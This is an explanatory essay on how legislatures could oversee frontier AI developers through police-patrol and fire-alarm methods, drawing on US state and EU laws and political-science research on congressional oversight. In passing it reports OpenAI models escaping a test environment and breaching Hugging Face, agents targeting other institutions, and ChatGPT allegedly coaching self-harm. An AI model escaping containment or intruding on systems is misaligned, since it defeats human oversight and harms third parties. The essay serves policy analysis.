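# Police patrol and fire alarm oversight of frontier AI developers by legislatures

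## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and for whom

Legislative oversight is the work a legislature does to find out how others are carrying out its laws, including whether an agency enforces a statute, where the money goes, and whether the agency's decisions still match what the legislators wanted. Political scientists have studied it mostly through the United States Congress and its dealings with federal agencies. In 1984, two of them, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, gave the two basic methods the names still used today: police patrol oversight, in which a legislature looks for itself, and fire alarm oversight, in which it relies on others to complain.

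Legislatures have begun to apply both methods to the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Statutes call these companies frontier developers and usually define them by the computing power they use in training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), for instance, covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, because a model helped someone build a weapon, attacked or stole without human supervision, or escaped its developer's control.

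Legislators can see very little of this from outside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) recounts that OpenAI itself informed the European regulator. Any scheme of oversight therefore has to bring problems to light, and legislators, who have many other demands on their time, have to keep using it after the bill has passed.

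### Principals and agents

The usual way of thinking about oversight comes from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out and knows more about how it is going. When a homeowner hires a roofer, the homeowner is the principal and the roofer is the agent. The roofer wants the roof to be sound but also wants to finish by Friday, and only the roofer sees what is under the tiles. Problems arise only when the two have different aims and unequal knowledge. The homeowner would not need to check the work if the roofer wanted exactly the same thing, and could refuse to pay for bad work if all of it were visible.

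Representative government links several of these relations in a chain. In Illinois, voters elect the General Assembly, which passed SB 315 and put the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in charge of it. That agency collects disclosure statements and incident reports from the developers. Auditors and courts are outside this chain. From 2028, each large developer must hire and pay an auditor every year to check its compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Courts impose the main penalties, but only when the Attorney General, who is elected separately statewide, brings a case. Several steps separate voters from the engineers who train a model, and at each step the people giving instructions know less than the people receiving them.

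The classic theory began with one of these steps, the delegation from a legislature to an agency. Congress creates an agency, gives it authority, funds it, and can take the authority back. A frontier developer has no such relationship with a legislature. OpenAI gained its ability to train models by raising money and buying computing power, not from Congress or California. It answers to its own board and investors, and no legislature can replace its managers or cut its budget.

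The word "agent" therefore fits the regulator well and the developer only loosely. Like an agent, though, a developer knows more than those overseeing it, and the reporting duties in these laws exist to reduce that gap. SB 315 also gives large developers some public work. They must write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks, or face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Although no legislator appointed it, a developer that writes rules on topics the General Assembly chose begins to resemble an agent.

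Besides imposing fines, courts decide whether an agency has kept to its instructions. In March 2026 the Department of Defense used a 2018 law on supply chain security to exclude Anthropic, which had refused to let the department use its Claude model for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, with one judge dissenting. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the panel misread the law, because the hearings and committee reports behind it concern people who covertly compromise the technology the government buys, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The word "manipulate" in the statute is broad enough to make the panel's reading possible. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Congress did not have to discover the problem itself, because the company with the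 most to lose brought it to court.

### Patrols and alarms

In police patrol oversight, the overseer checks a sample of conduct for violations on its own initiative. A health department does this when its inspectors pick restaurants from a list and visit unannounced. In fire alarm oversight, the overseer sets rules that let others detect and report violations, and responds to their reports. The health department does this when it gives diners a number to call and sends an inspector after a report of food poisoning.

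McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators would sensibly prefer alarms mainly because patrols use up staff time even when there is nothing to find. A legislature can patrol its regulator or wait for complaints about it, and the regulator has the same choice with developers. Under AI laws, an alarm that alerts the regulator may not alert the legislature. When a developer in Illinois reports a critical safety incident (the statutory term for events such as a loss of control that injures someone), the report goes to the agency and the Attorney General's office. Those officials may pass it on to the General Assembly, but they are only required to send a yearly summary, starting in 2029, with the incidents anonymised and aggregated. California's officials likewise may share incident reports with legislators but don't have to.

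### The supervisors in December 2026

Three American states now have frontier AI laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as sharing one "core regulatory template", which California set and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's AI Act places its own duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that covers roughly the same models. The United States has no federal frontier AI statute, only a bill, the FRONTIER Act.

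| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Law since late 2025; in force | Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended by S.8828 | Law since late 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Law since 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues |
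| European Union: AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties in application since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| United States: FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced on 23 July 2026; sponsor has since revised it | Would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

Capitol News Illinois reports that the California and New York laws were signed in late 2025, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the date Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law. Going by these dates, California's emergency office and the European Commission are the only supervisors in the table whose duties are already in effect.

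California and Illinois both assigned the supervision of frontier AI developers to offices that spend most of their time on wildfires, floods and other disasters, and New York assigned it to its financial regulator. These offices know how to take an urgent report and whom to call about it, but to evaluate an AI model they will rely heavily on what developers and auditors tell them. The European Commission has a specialised office and is the sole enforcer of the EU's duties on these models.

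Coverage is a weak spot in the American laws. All three states define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a supervisor with a clear mandate may still find that it doesn't cover the model in question. The Institute for Law & AI expects more efficient training methods to produce models below the 10²⁶ threshold that are more capable than today's best. It also notes that public data is not enough to determine whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above the threshold.

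Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first circulated the contents of the federal FRONTIER Act within a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill was referred in July to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. To that end, the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would have preempted, or displaced, state law on the same matters, barring states from imposing their own substantive obligations on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. By early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), neither Trahan's revised version nor its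 two main rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would preempt stronger state laws.

If Congress passes a bill of that kind, developers will still answer to several legislatures at once. Illinois has planned for this by letting its agency designate a federal law with equivalent reporting and audit requirements. A developer that declares it will follow that law meets the state's requirements to the extent that it actually does so. SB 315 also forbids cities and counties to regulate frontier models at all.

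The federal executive has been supervising developers without waiting for Congress. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) describes a June 2026 White House executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for some developers to share models with the government before release. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This kind of supervision can move fast, but the chain from voters to developers then runs through the President alone, and Congress has written no frontier AI statute by which to judge the executive's performance.

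### What a legislature can do itself

Hearings are the quickest tool. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at a series of hearings. Committees can invite witnesses or order them to appear by subpoena, and the rules on who may issue a subpoena vary by committee. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reported in a May 2026 guide for congressional staff that the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee could subpoena documents and witnesses without the consent of the senior member from the other party. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate commerce committee, was seeking the same power.

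That guide lists fifteen committees with some role in AI policy. Several of them already oversee the Department of Commerce, where all three federal bills would place the new regulator. House Energy and Commerce has jurisdiction over the department as a whole, the House science committee over its standards institute, and Senate Banking over its export control bureau. Any of these committees could begin police patrol oversight, but each has reason to assume that another is already doing it.

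The European Parliament can question the Commission and, in the extreme case, remove it by a vote of censure, but it cannot compel a company's executives to testify.

Budgets work more slowly than hearings. A legislature can fund more inspectors or cut funding for an office it dislikes. Illinois has given up some of this control by charging the cost of administering SB 315 to the large developers, each paying a proportional share. This should also protect the agency if the General Assembly loses interest, which may be the more important effect.

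Statutes are the strongest tool legislatures have, but also the hardest to use. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Congress has also shaped AI oversight by declining to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, and the three state laws in the table were all enacted later. Even a legislature that passes laws readily needs help keeping them current. After the Hugging Face breach, California's SB 53 needed a wider definition of a reportable incident, and an executive order directed state agencies to recommend one.

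The remaining work needs people who work on it every day and know the technology. Developers in Illinois will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and somebody has to read the report whether or not the General Assembly is in session. Somebody also has to test models and review internal records that developers may insist on showing only on their own premises, with limits on taking notes. Prosecutors have to decide which violations justify a lawsuit. A committee can ask a chief executive under oath whether a model has ever broken out of its test environment, but it needs someone who has seen the logs to check the answer.

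## The police patrol and fire alarm argument and its tests in Congress

When McCubbins and Schwartz named the two methods, many political scientists thought Congress did little oversight of any kind. Seymour Scher had explained in 1963 that a sensible legislator might not bother to supervise an agency, because it took a lot of work, legislators lacked the means to do it well, and they had little to gain. John Bibby called oversight Congress's "neglected function" in 1968. A year later, Theodore Lowi complained that Congress was granting agencies broad powers in vague statutes and letting interest groups decide how the agencies used them.

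McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that members of Congress preferred fire alarms to police patrols, and that critics had mistaken this preference for neglect. Anyone who looked only for patrols, they argued, would miss most of the oversight. Some scholars had blamed the apparent neglect on modern policy being too complex for legislators to follow. Others thought that Congress left agencies alone on principle, or that it had split its authority among too many committees for any of them to oversee agencies effectively.

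### From three assumptions to a preference for alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz start from what they call a technological assumption, that Congress can use either method or combine them. Legislators and their staff patrol by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, visiting sites and holding hearings, and Congress bears the cost. Congress sets up an alarm by giving citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge an agency in court, or help in acting together. A common example is the rule that an agency must publish a draft regulation and take comments before making it final. This gives anyone the regulation would hurt time to object and to take the objection to a member of Congress.

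The motivational assumption is that members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they seek credit from their supporters and try to avoid blame. The institutional assumption is that agencies act as agents of Congress, so an agency will usually respond when the people who control its powers and budget object.

A hypothetical example shows why a committee would prefer alarms. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, and 20 of them harm people whose votes the committee's members want. If staff have time to examine 50 decisions at random, they can expect to find one of the 20. They will spend the rest of their time on decisions that no one minds, and the voters harmed by the other 19 will get no help. If those voters can complain, staff can start with cases where someone will be grateful for a remedy. The voters and their lawyers also do the searching at their own expense, and courts or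 the agency itself will settle some of the complaints before they reach Congress.

McCubbins and Schwartz add that alarms serve the public better. Congress often states its goals so vaguely that an inspector could not tell whether an agency had violated them. Complaints give legislators concrete cases from which to work out what they want the law to mean. Asya Magazinnik, who teaches the article in the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, summarises it as concluding that the bureaucracy is accountable to Congress "in the most democratic possible way".

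That last step is the least secure, because a complaint needs someone who knows about the harm and can make a legislator listen. People will not complain about a danger, however serious, if they do not know that an agency has exposed them to it. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) later addressed the separate question of when legislators can learn anything from what an outsider tells them. Researchers have since been able to check the rest of the argument, which concerns how much Congress patrols, who in Congress acts on a complaint, and whether agencies change afterwards, against records of what Congress did.

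### How much Congress patrols

Hearings are the easiest form of oversight to count. *Keeping a Watchful Eye*, a 1990 book by the political scientist Joel Aberbach, documented that Congress was doing more oversight than it used to. Aberbach attributed this partly to members and committees having more staff, which made investigations easier. Divided government, in which the president's party does not control Congress, had also become more common. It made laws harder to pass, and members turned to investigations instead.

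MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found the same growth over a longer period, though it was uneven. In *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, they used keywords to identify oversight hearings in a database of congressional hearings from 1947 to 2010. Chambers averaged about 292 days of oversight hearings a year, ranging from 11 to 926. McGrath (2012), covering 1947 to 2006, concluded that committees hold hearings mainly when they disagree with an agency about policy and have the capacity to hold hearings easily.

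These figures make it hard to argue that Congress neglects oversight. They are weaker evidence on whether it prefers fire alarms, because a hearing can be either type. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation. The committee did the investigating, but it was responding to an alarm. Keyword searches cannot distinguish hearings prompted by an alarm from those a committee schedules unprompted.

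MacDonald and McGrath offer evidence that committees sometimes look for problems on their own initiative. They wanted to explain why Congress holds so many hearings when one party controls both branches and has less to quarrel about. They argue that agencies make decisions under one president that the other party in Congress dislikes but cannot reverse. When that party wins the presidency, agency leaders become friendly, and committees can use hearings to get the old decisions changed without passing a law. Under Ronald Reagan, for example, a new general counsel at the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission cut back enforcement of discrimination law. The statute had not changed, so Democrats in 1993 could ask the agency to restore enforcement without passing a new one.

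In the data, a chamber whose party had just gained the presidency held about 85 more days of oversight hearings a year, more than 28% of the average, than one whose party had held both the chamber and the presidency for longer. This increase was statistically indistinguishable from the increase when the chamber and the president belong to opposing parties. It was also larger when the other party had held the presidency for a long time. The model predicts about 450 hearing days a year in the House after four years of the other party's control and over 625 after twelve. The evidence for this effect of time is weaker than the evidence for the increase itself, because the data contain only seven such changes of control and the estimate is significant only at the loosest conventional level.

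A second data set, covering 1999 to 2011, links hearings to particular agencies. In these periods, committees concentrated on agencies whose outlook was close to their own, which makes more sense if they wanted cooperation than if they wanted a target for criticism. MacDonald and McGrath note that they observed hearings, not changes in policy.

A former staff director of a House committee estimated that each hour of hearings took perhaps a hundred hours of staff work. At four hours a day, 85 extra days of hearings would take 34,000 hours, or roughly seventeen people working full time for a year. McCubbins and Schwartz were right that patrols take a lot of work, but Congress does that work when it expects a policy benefit. A theory based only on members seeking credit from constituents does not easily explain why the work would increase sharply after a change of president.

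The trend may since have reversed. MacDonald (2023) followed one committee over a long period and found that a shrinking share of its non-legislative hearing agenda concerned the bureaucracy. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a broader complaint by Elaine Kamarck of the Brookings Institution that Congress still reacts to scandals in agencies but has become less willing to monitor them in advance. However, Selin and a colleague argue in *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) that Congress oversees agencies far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had considered. A decline in hearings could therefore overstate the decline in oversight. It would still matter for patrols, because a public hearing is one of the few occasions when a committee must put its questions on the record.

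### Who answers an alarm

In the 1984 argument, Congress responds when an alarm goes off, which requires at least one of its hundreds of members to decide that the complaint is worth their time. *What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) studied that decision in the dispute over the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) late 1996 proposal for stricter limits on smog and soot. Manufacturers, utilities and mining companies warned of lost jobs and disputed the science, while health and environmental groups defended the proposal.

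Hall and Miler counted every substantive argument that each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee made for or against the rule, in letters to the EPA and at five hearings. Some members made none. The most active opponent made 40 and the most active supporter made 22. Hall and Miler also interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists on both sides, gave them a list of the committee's members, and asked how often they had been in touch with each office.

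Industry lobbyists had about twice as many contacts with members as the health and environmental groups did. Both sides spent most of their effort on members who already agreed with them. Industry had more than three contacts with firm allies for each one with an uncommitted member, even though its lobbying budget, reported at the time as over $40 million, was large enough to lobby every member.

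Hall and Miler think the lobbyists were helping sympathetic members rather than trying to change minds. A sympathetic member may want to challenge an agency but have no staff free to read the epidemiology. Lobbyists supply the analysis, draft the questions and explain the research. One lobbyist described "panic calls" from young staffers who needed questions just before a hearing. The lobbyists in effect serve as extra staff, so the member does more.

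The estimates fit that account. With other factors held constant, a friendly member made about one argument for the rule with no contacts from health and environmental groups, and almost four with 30 contacts. For industry's allies, 30 contacts raised the number of arguments from about 2.5 to four, and 80 contacts added ten. Industry had 30 or more contacts with nine members, whereas the health and environmental groups had more than 30 with only one. Campaign contributions made no detectable difference, even though more than half the committee had received at least $30,000 from groups opposed to the rule.

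Lobbyists might have picked out the members who were about to speak up anyway. Hall and Miler found no sign of this in statistical tests, but the tests covered only 51 members and one unusually prominent rule, so they provide only limited evidence. Their result concerns how hard legislators pushed, and they do not claim that the pushing changed the rule. President Clinton approved the stricter standards in June 1997.

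The study supports the 1984 argument in one respect. Outsiders carry even more of the burden of oversight than McCubbins and Schwartz supposed, since they help with the response as well as the complaint. But legislators who depend on this help will respond more strongly when a rich group complains. Residents of polluted districts had less influence. Members from these districts who opposed the rule did soften their criticism, but those who supported it argued no harder than supporters from cleaner districts. Hall and Miler warn that legislators' oversight priorities may favour wealthy interests even if their votes do not, which would fall far short of the most democratic form of accountability.

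### Whether agencies change afterwards

McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that agencies would respond once Congress objected. Terry Moe, another political scientist, complained in 1987 that such theories listed the rewards and punishments available to Congress and simply assumed they worked. No one measured the effect on a large scale for decades.

Feinstein (2018) begins *Congress in the Administrative State* with a case where oversight seems to have worked. In the summer of 2000 Americans learned that faulty Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths. Congress passed a law that year requiring the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build, by mid-2002, a system for collecting manufacturers' accident claims. New officials took over the agency after the 2000 election and were slow to build it. In 2002 a House subcommittee called in the agency's head, and several members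 criticised the delay. The agency finished the first phase nine months later and issued its first recall based on the data two years after that.

The agency might have finished anyway. To measure the effect of hearings, Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from inspectors general, newspaper editorials, and lists of management problems kept by Congress's audit office. Feinstein checked whether Congress held a hearing on each of these "infractions" within a year and whether the same criticism came up again the following year. Infractions that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. Feinstein estimates that hearings kept 47 infractions a year from recurring, out of an average of 656.

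A weakness of this measure is that criticism can stop either because the agency fixed the problem or because the critics moved on. An editorial board may well lose interest once Congress has taken up a cause. Inspectors general are less likely to, but the count combines all these sources.

Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, an outcome that is easier to measure. A federal agency makes an improper payment when it pays the wrong amount or pays someone it should not have paid at all, such as a doctor with a revoked licence. Both parties want fewer of these payments, which came to $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. Agencies estimate their own rates by auditing samples of past payments. Congressional committees held 80 hearings on the subject from fiscal 2003 to 2021. They summoned different agencies in different years, so Ban and Hill could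 compare agencies that had been called to testify with agencies that had not.

Hearings reduced improper payments only slightly. The White House budget office has treated a fall of one percentage point a year as a success for a programme, and the average effect of a hearing was roughly a tenth of that. Improper payment rates appeared to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because officials looked harder and found more errors. Across all programmes that had to report, the average rate was 4.0% in 2005 and 5.9% in 2021.

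Committees do not choose witnesses at random, so a hearing could look useful only because the agency's improper payment rate was about to fall for other reasons. Ban and Hill found no earlier trend in the rates that predicted which agencies would have to testify. Their estimate leaves out anything agencies do because they know Congress could call them at any time. Some improper payments are also very hard to prevent. The tax authorities struggle to verify claims for a credit for low-paid workers, which is the main reason more than a fifth of the Treasury's payments in the data count as improper.

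That may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The highway agency had one overdue task that it knew how to finish, whereas a health department with a payment problem has to change the paperwork of thousands of doctors. Congressional staff told Ban and Hill that hearings work by moving an item up an agency's list of priorities, and one said, "Things aren't prioritized without public attention." If so, hearings should have the most effect when the agency can solve the problem but has been putting it off.

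Committees do not always respond to fire alarms. Only Congress as a whole can pass a law to punish an agency, so a committee that exposes a problem may provoke legislation it dislikes. Feinstein found that committees take this into account and leave some agencies alone when their own views differ from those of the full chamber. The subcommittee that pressed the highway agency about tyres in 2002 held no hearings that year on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which it also supervised, although consumer groups were criticising the commission heavily.

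### When each overseer waits for another

Congress often gives several committees authority over the same agency. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, uses a mathematical model to show why adding overseers does not always increase oversight, even if they all want the same thing.

The model has two principals, which one can think of as committees, and one agency that carries out a project for both. The project's cost is *D* = *θ* − *ξ*, where *θ* is how expensive the work is for reasons outside the agency's control and *ξ* is the agency's effort to save money. The committees see *D*, but only the agency knows *θ* and *ξ*, so it can make little effort and blame the high cost on difficult conditions. Each committee may pay for an audit, which reveals *θ* with some probability. Both committees learn what either audit finds, because oversight tends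 to happen in public and committees follow one another's work. After the audits, each committee decides how to reward or punish the agency, for instance with praise or harsh questioning at a hearing.

If the committees know *θ*, they get the same effort from the agency as a single overseer who knows it. If they don't, they get less effort than a single overseer who doesn't know it either, because each committee sets its rewards without counting what the other loses when the agency works less. An audit is therefore valuable to both committees, but only one has to pay for it, so each has a reason to leave it to the other.

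Suppose two committees could each conduct an audit that always succeeds. Let *C* be the audit's cost, *X* the value of the information to each committee, and *Z* the value of the publicity, which goes only to the committee that conducts the audit. A committee acting alone will audit only if *C* is less than *X* + *Z*, but the audit is worthwhile for the two together whenever *C* is less than 2*X* + *Z*. If *C* falls between these amounts, neither committee audits, even though their combined benefit would exceed the cost. For example, if the information is worth 20 to each committee, the publicity is worth 4 and the audit costs 30, each committee declines because it would receive a benefit of only 24, though the joint benefit would be 44. Committees will still conduct audits that are cheap or that bring the chair enough publicity.

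Improving an audit can reduce both the chance that anyone learns the truth and the committees' joint gain, because a second audit may no longer be worth its cost. Suppose an audit costs 4.9 and succeeds half the time, there is no publicity, and the information is still worth 20 to each committee. If one committee audits, a second audit raises the chance of learning the truth from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth 5 to the second committee, so it audits too. If each audit instead succeeds 60% of the time, a second one raises the chance from 60% to 84%. That increase is worth only 4.8, so the second committee leaves the work to the first. The chance that anyone learns the truth therefore falls from 75% to 60%, and the committees' joint gain after costs falls from 20.2 to 19.1.

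In Gailmard's model, either side of the old dispute can be right, since Congress neglects oversight or does the right amount depending on how much of legislators' resources it takes. The main disagreement with McCubbins and Schwartz is over how much legislators must give up to get information from an alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz treat it as almost nothing, while Gailmard assumes that legislators spend time or favours. Gailmard also suggests that agencies may know things interest groups cannot find out and so cannot report. Congress can therefore neglect any oversight that takes legislators' resources, including alarms.

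Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) surveyed federal executives and found that Congress had less influence over an agency's policy, relative to the president, when more committees oversaw the agency. This may be because committees leave the work to each other, or because they give the agency conflicting instructions.

Feinstein nevertheless recommends overlapping committees, so that a single committee with unusual views cannot protect an agency by ignoring it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a second committee is useful when the first has a reason to ignore an agency, but much less useful when each would rather leave the work to the other. Giving one committee the main duty and another the right to step in would address both problems better than giving every committee the same vague responsibility.

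### What survives of the argument, and two predictions for AI

The argument has held up best on the effort that oversight requires. Oversight takes a lot of staff time, committees do more of it when it becomes easier, and legislators will accept help from anyone who offers to do the reading. The charge that Congress simply neglects oversight has not held up, at least for the decades these studies cover. McCubbins and Schwartz were too confident about the effect of complaints. Somebody in Congress has to want to act on a complaint, wealthy groups can make acting easier, and the agency may improve only slightly. They assumed that legislators think only of the next election, but committees also want to change policy and will patrol without a complaint when a friendly administration gives them the chance.

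For AI, this suggests that legislatures will enact alarms more readily than patrols they must pay for. A duty to report incidents or a rule protecting whistleblowers costs a legislature little and lets members say that they have acted. A permanent staff of inspectors needs money every year and, if it does its job, may produce nothing a member can announce. But Congress was willing to require regular sampling of improper payments, which is a form of patrol, because the agencies had to carry it out. The annual audits in Illinois's SB 315 are also patrols, and they fit the prediction because developers will pay for them. A legislature that hired its own engineers to examine frontier models, and kept funding them through years without an incident, would be evidence against the prediction.

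The other prediction is that legislators' attention will follow shocks and then fade. The publicity from an accident makes a hearing worth the effort for a committee chair. In the summer of 2000 the three main American television networks ran 110 evening news stories on Firestone tyres or tyre safety, and Congress passed legislation the same year. The 2010 oil spill likewise led to an investigation, which found that the agency in charge of offshore drilling had failed to balance revenue against safety, and then to a law reorganising the agency. After the coverage ends, each hour of hearings still takes a hundred hours of preparation, and other subjects compete for that time.

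Legislators' attention does not always fade. The House subcommittee returned to tyre safety in 2002, after the story had left the news, and committees have held hearings on improper payments for two decades without a single major scandal. Earlier laws had given them reasons to return, by setting a deadline for the highway agency and requiring the spending agencies to publish their error rates. The prediction would fail for AI if hearings and funding stayed near their peak two or three years after a serious incident, with no such deadline or report to bring legislators back.

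## When an outside alarm can inform a legislature about an AI developer

Legislators who receive a warning about an AI model usually cannot check it themselves. The person warning them may know far more than they do and may benefit from being believed. In 1984 McCubbins and Schwartz largely assumed that complaints would tell Congress what it needed to know. Ten years later McCubbins and another political scientist, Arthur Lupia, worked out when legislators can learn from someone who might be lying.

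### When legislators can believe a warning

The model in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) begins after an agency has proposed a new policy. A legislature must accept the proposal or keep the existing policy, but does not know which would serve it better. An informant who knows tells the legislature whether the proposal is better or worse, but may lie. A verifier, such as a rival informant, may then reveal the truth. Before deciding, the legislature can also spend resources on its own investigation, which is a police patrol. Lupia and McCubbins wrote about agencies, but the reasoning also fits a developer that plans to release an AI model while an overseer decides whether to intervene.

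The informant must know the facts, which the model assumes. Legislators also need a reason to trust the message. The informant may want the same outcome as they do, may face a penalty for lying, or may expect someone to verify the claim. Legislators can also learn from what people do, if the action is visible and requires a sacrifice from whoever takes it. If none of these four conditions holds, legislators learn nothing from a warning, and a legislature that cannot afford a patrol has in effect given its authority away.

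A penalty for lying can help legislators rule out some harmful plans. In an example from *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), an informant receives $19 if the legislature accepts plan X, $24 if it accepts plan Y, and $11 if it rejects the agency's proposal. Lying costs the informant $10. If the proposal is a harmful version of X, lying to get it accepted would gain the informant only $8, so the informant tells the truth. Lying about a harmful version of Y would gain $13, which is worth the penalty. Legislators who hear that the plan is an improvement therefore know it is not a harmful version of X, but it could still be a harmful version of Y.

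Informants deciding whether to lie consider how likely they are to be punished as well as the penalty in the statute. If an overseer catches one lie in ten and punishes half of those it catches, a $1 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of $50,000 and deters only lies worth less than that to the informant. $50,000 is very little to a company deciding whether to release a product worth billions.

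A costly action shows how much is at stake for the person who takes it. Someone who spends $100 on a proposal must expect it to be worth at least $100 to them. An engineer who gives up a well-paid job to warn about a model shows that the matter is important to them, though they may still be wrong about the model.

The people who raise alarms often don't share the legislature's interests. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that they are mostly people who stand to win or lose from the regulation, and that they want more extreme policies than the legislature, which has to balance competing groups. But legislators generally know about this bias. They have a better idea of what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association want from air quality rules than of what effects the current rules have. They can therefore discount a predictable complaint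 and pay more attention when a group says something that hurts its own case.

That leaves verification, which legislators can encourage by hearing from opponents who are eager to expose each other's mistakes. Lupia and McCubbins expect this to work best on issues that matter to many informed interests. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) reach a stricter conclusion about elections. When a challenger accuses a politician of misconduct, voters must be able to check the accusation very easily, or the politician can dismiss it as fake. Few claims about a frontier model are that easy to check. Testing a released model may require expensive computing, and testing an unreleased one requires the developer's permission.

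### Who could raise an alarm about a frontier developer

Users know how a model responded to them, and they can often keep the conversation as evidence. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate suits that they had coordinated, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. A legislator can understand a written record of such a conversation without an engineer's help.

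Users are a much weaker source of alarms when a model helps them do something dangerous. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that provide benefits. Clients complain when an agency refuses them a benefit but not when it grants one by mistake. Similarly, someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon will not report that it answered. Users also cannot report on models they have never used, such as those a developer is still testing.

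Injured third parties have a stronger reason to complain, and they can show the damage. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face had an identifiable victim. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other alleged targets of AI agents, including a university library in New Mexico and an Australian government healthcare database. But a victim may notice an intrusion without knowing that an AI model caused it or whose model it was, and a business may prefer to hide a breach from its customers. Even a prompt and accurate complaint comes after the harm has occurred.

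Outside researchers can look for problems before anyone is hurt. A scientist who publishes a false result risks their reputation, and others can repeat the test if the developer has kept the model available. These conditions help a legislature learn from researchers' findings, but most researchers can examine only what a company has released, and those who rely on a developer for early access have a reason not to annoy it.

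Rival firms understand the technology better than almost anyone else outside the company, but they have a motive to exaggerate a competitor's risks. Noll (1996), in *Reforming Risk Regulation*, recalls that nineteenth-century investors in direct-current electricity persuaded several American states that alternating current was more dangerous. The claim was false and delayed the better technology in those states for several years. An AI developer accused by a competitor would have the expertise to answer, so legislators could learn from the exchange. But if all the leading developers share a weakness, none of them gains by drawing attention to it.

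Employees can see test results and internal records before a model is released. Those who report a problem may risk their jobs, their shares in the company and their chances of working elsewhere in a small industry. This risk makes their reports more credible, but it also keeps other employees silent. Legal protection for whistleblowers reduces the risk, so a legislature is likely to hear from more employees but can infer less from the fact that one has spoken. It then needs another reason to trust them, such as access to the records they describe.

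The developer normally knows the most and has the most to lose from a bad report, so legislators can learn a good deal when it admits a problem. The nonprofits' complaint cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so this statement is more credible than one made in a speech. But a company selling shares also has a reason to list every risk it can think of, because investors who were warned have a weaker case if they lose money, so the filing is better evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously than of how likely the danger is.

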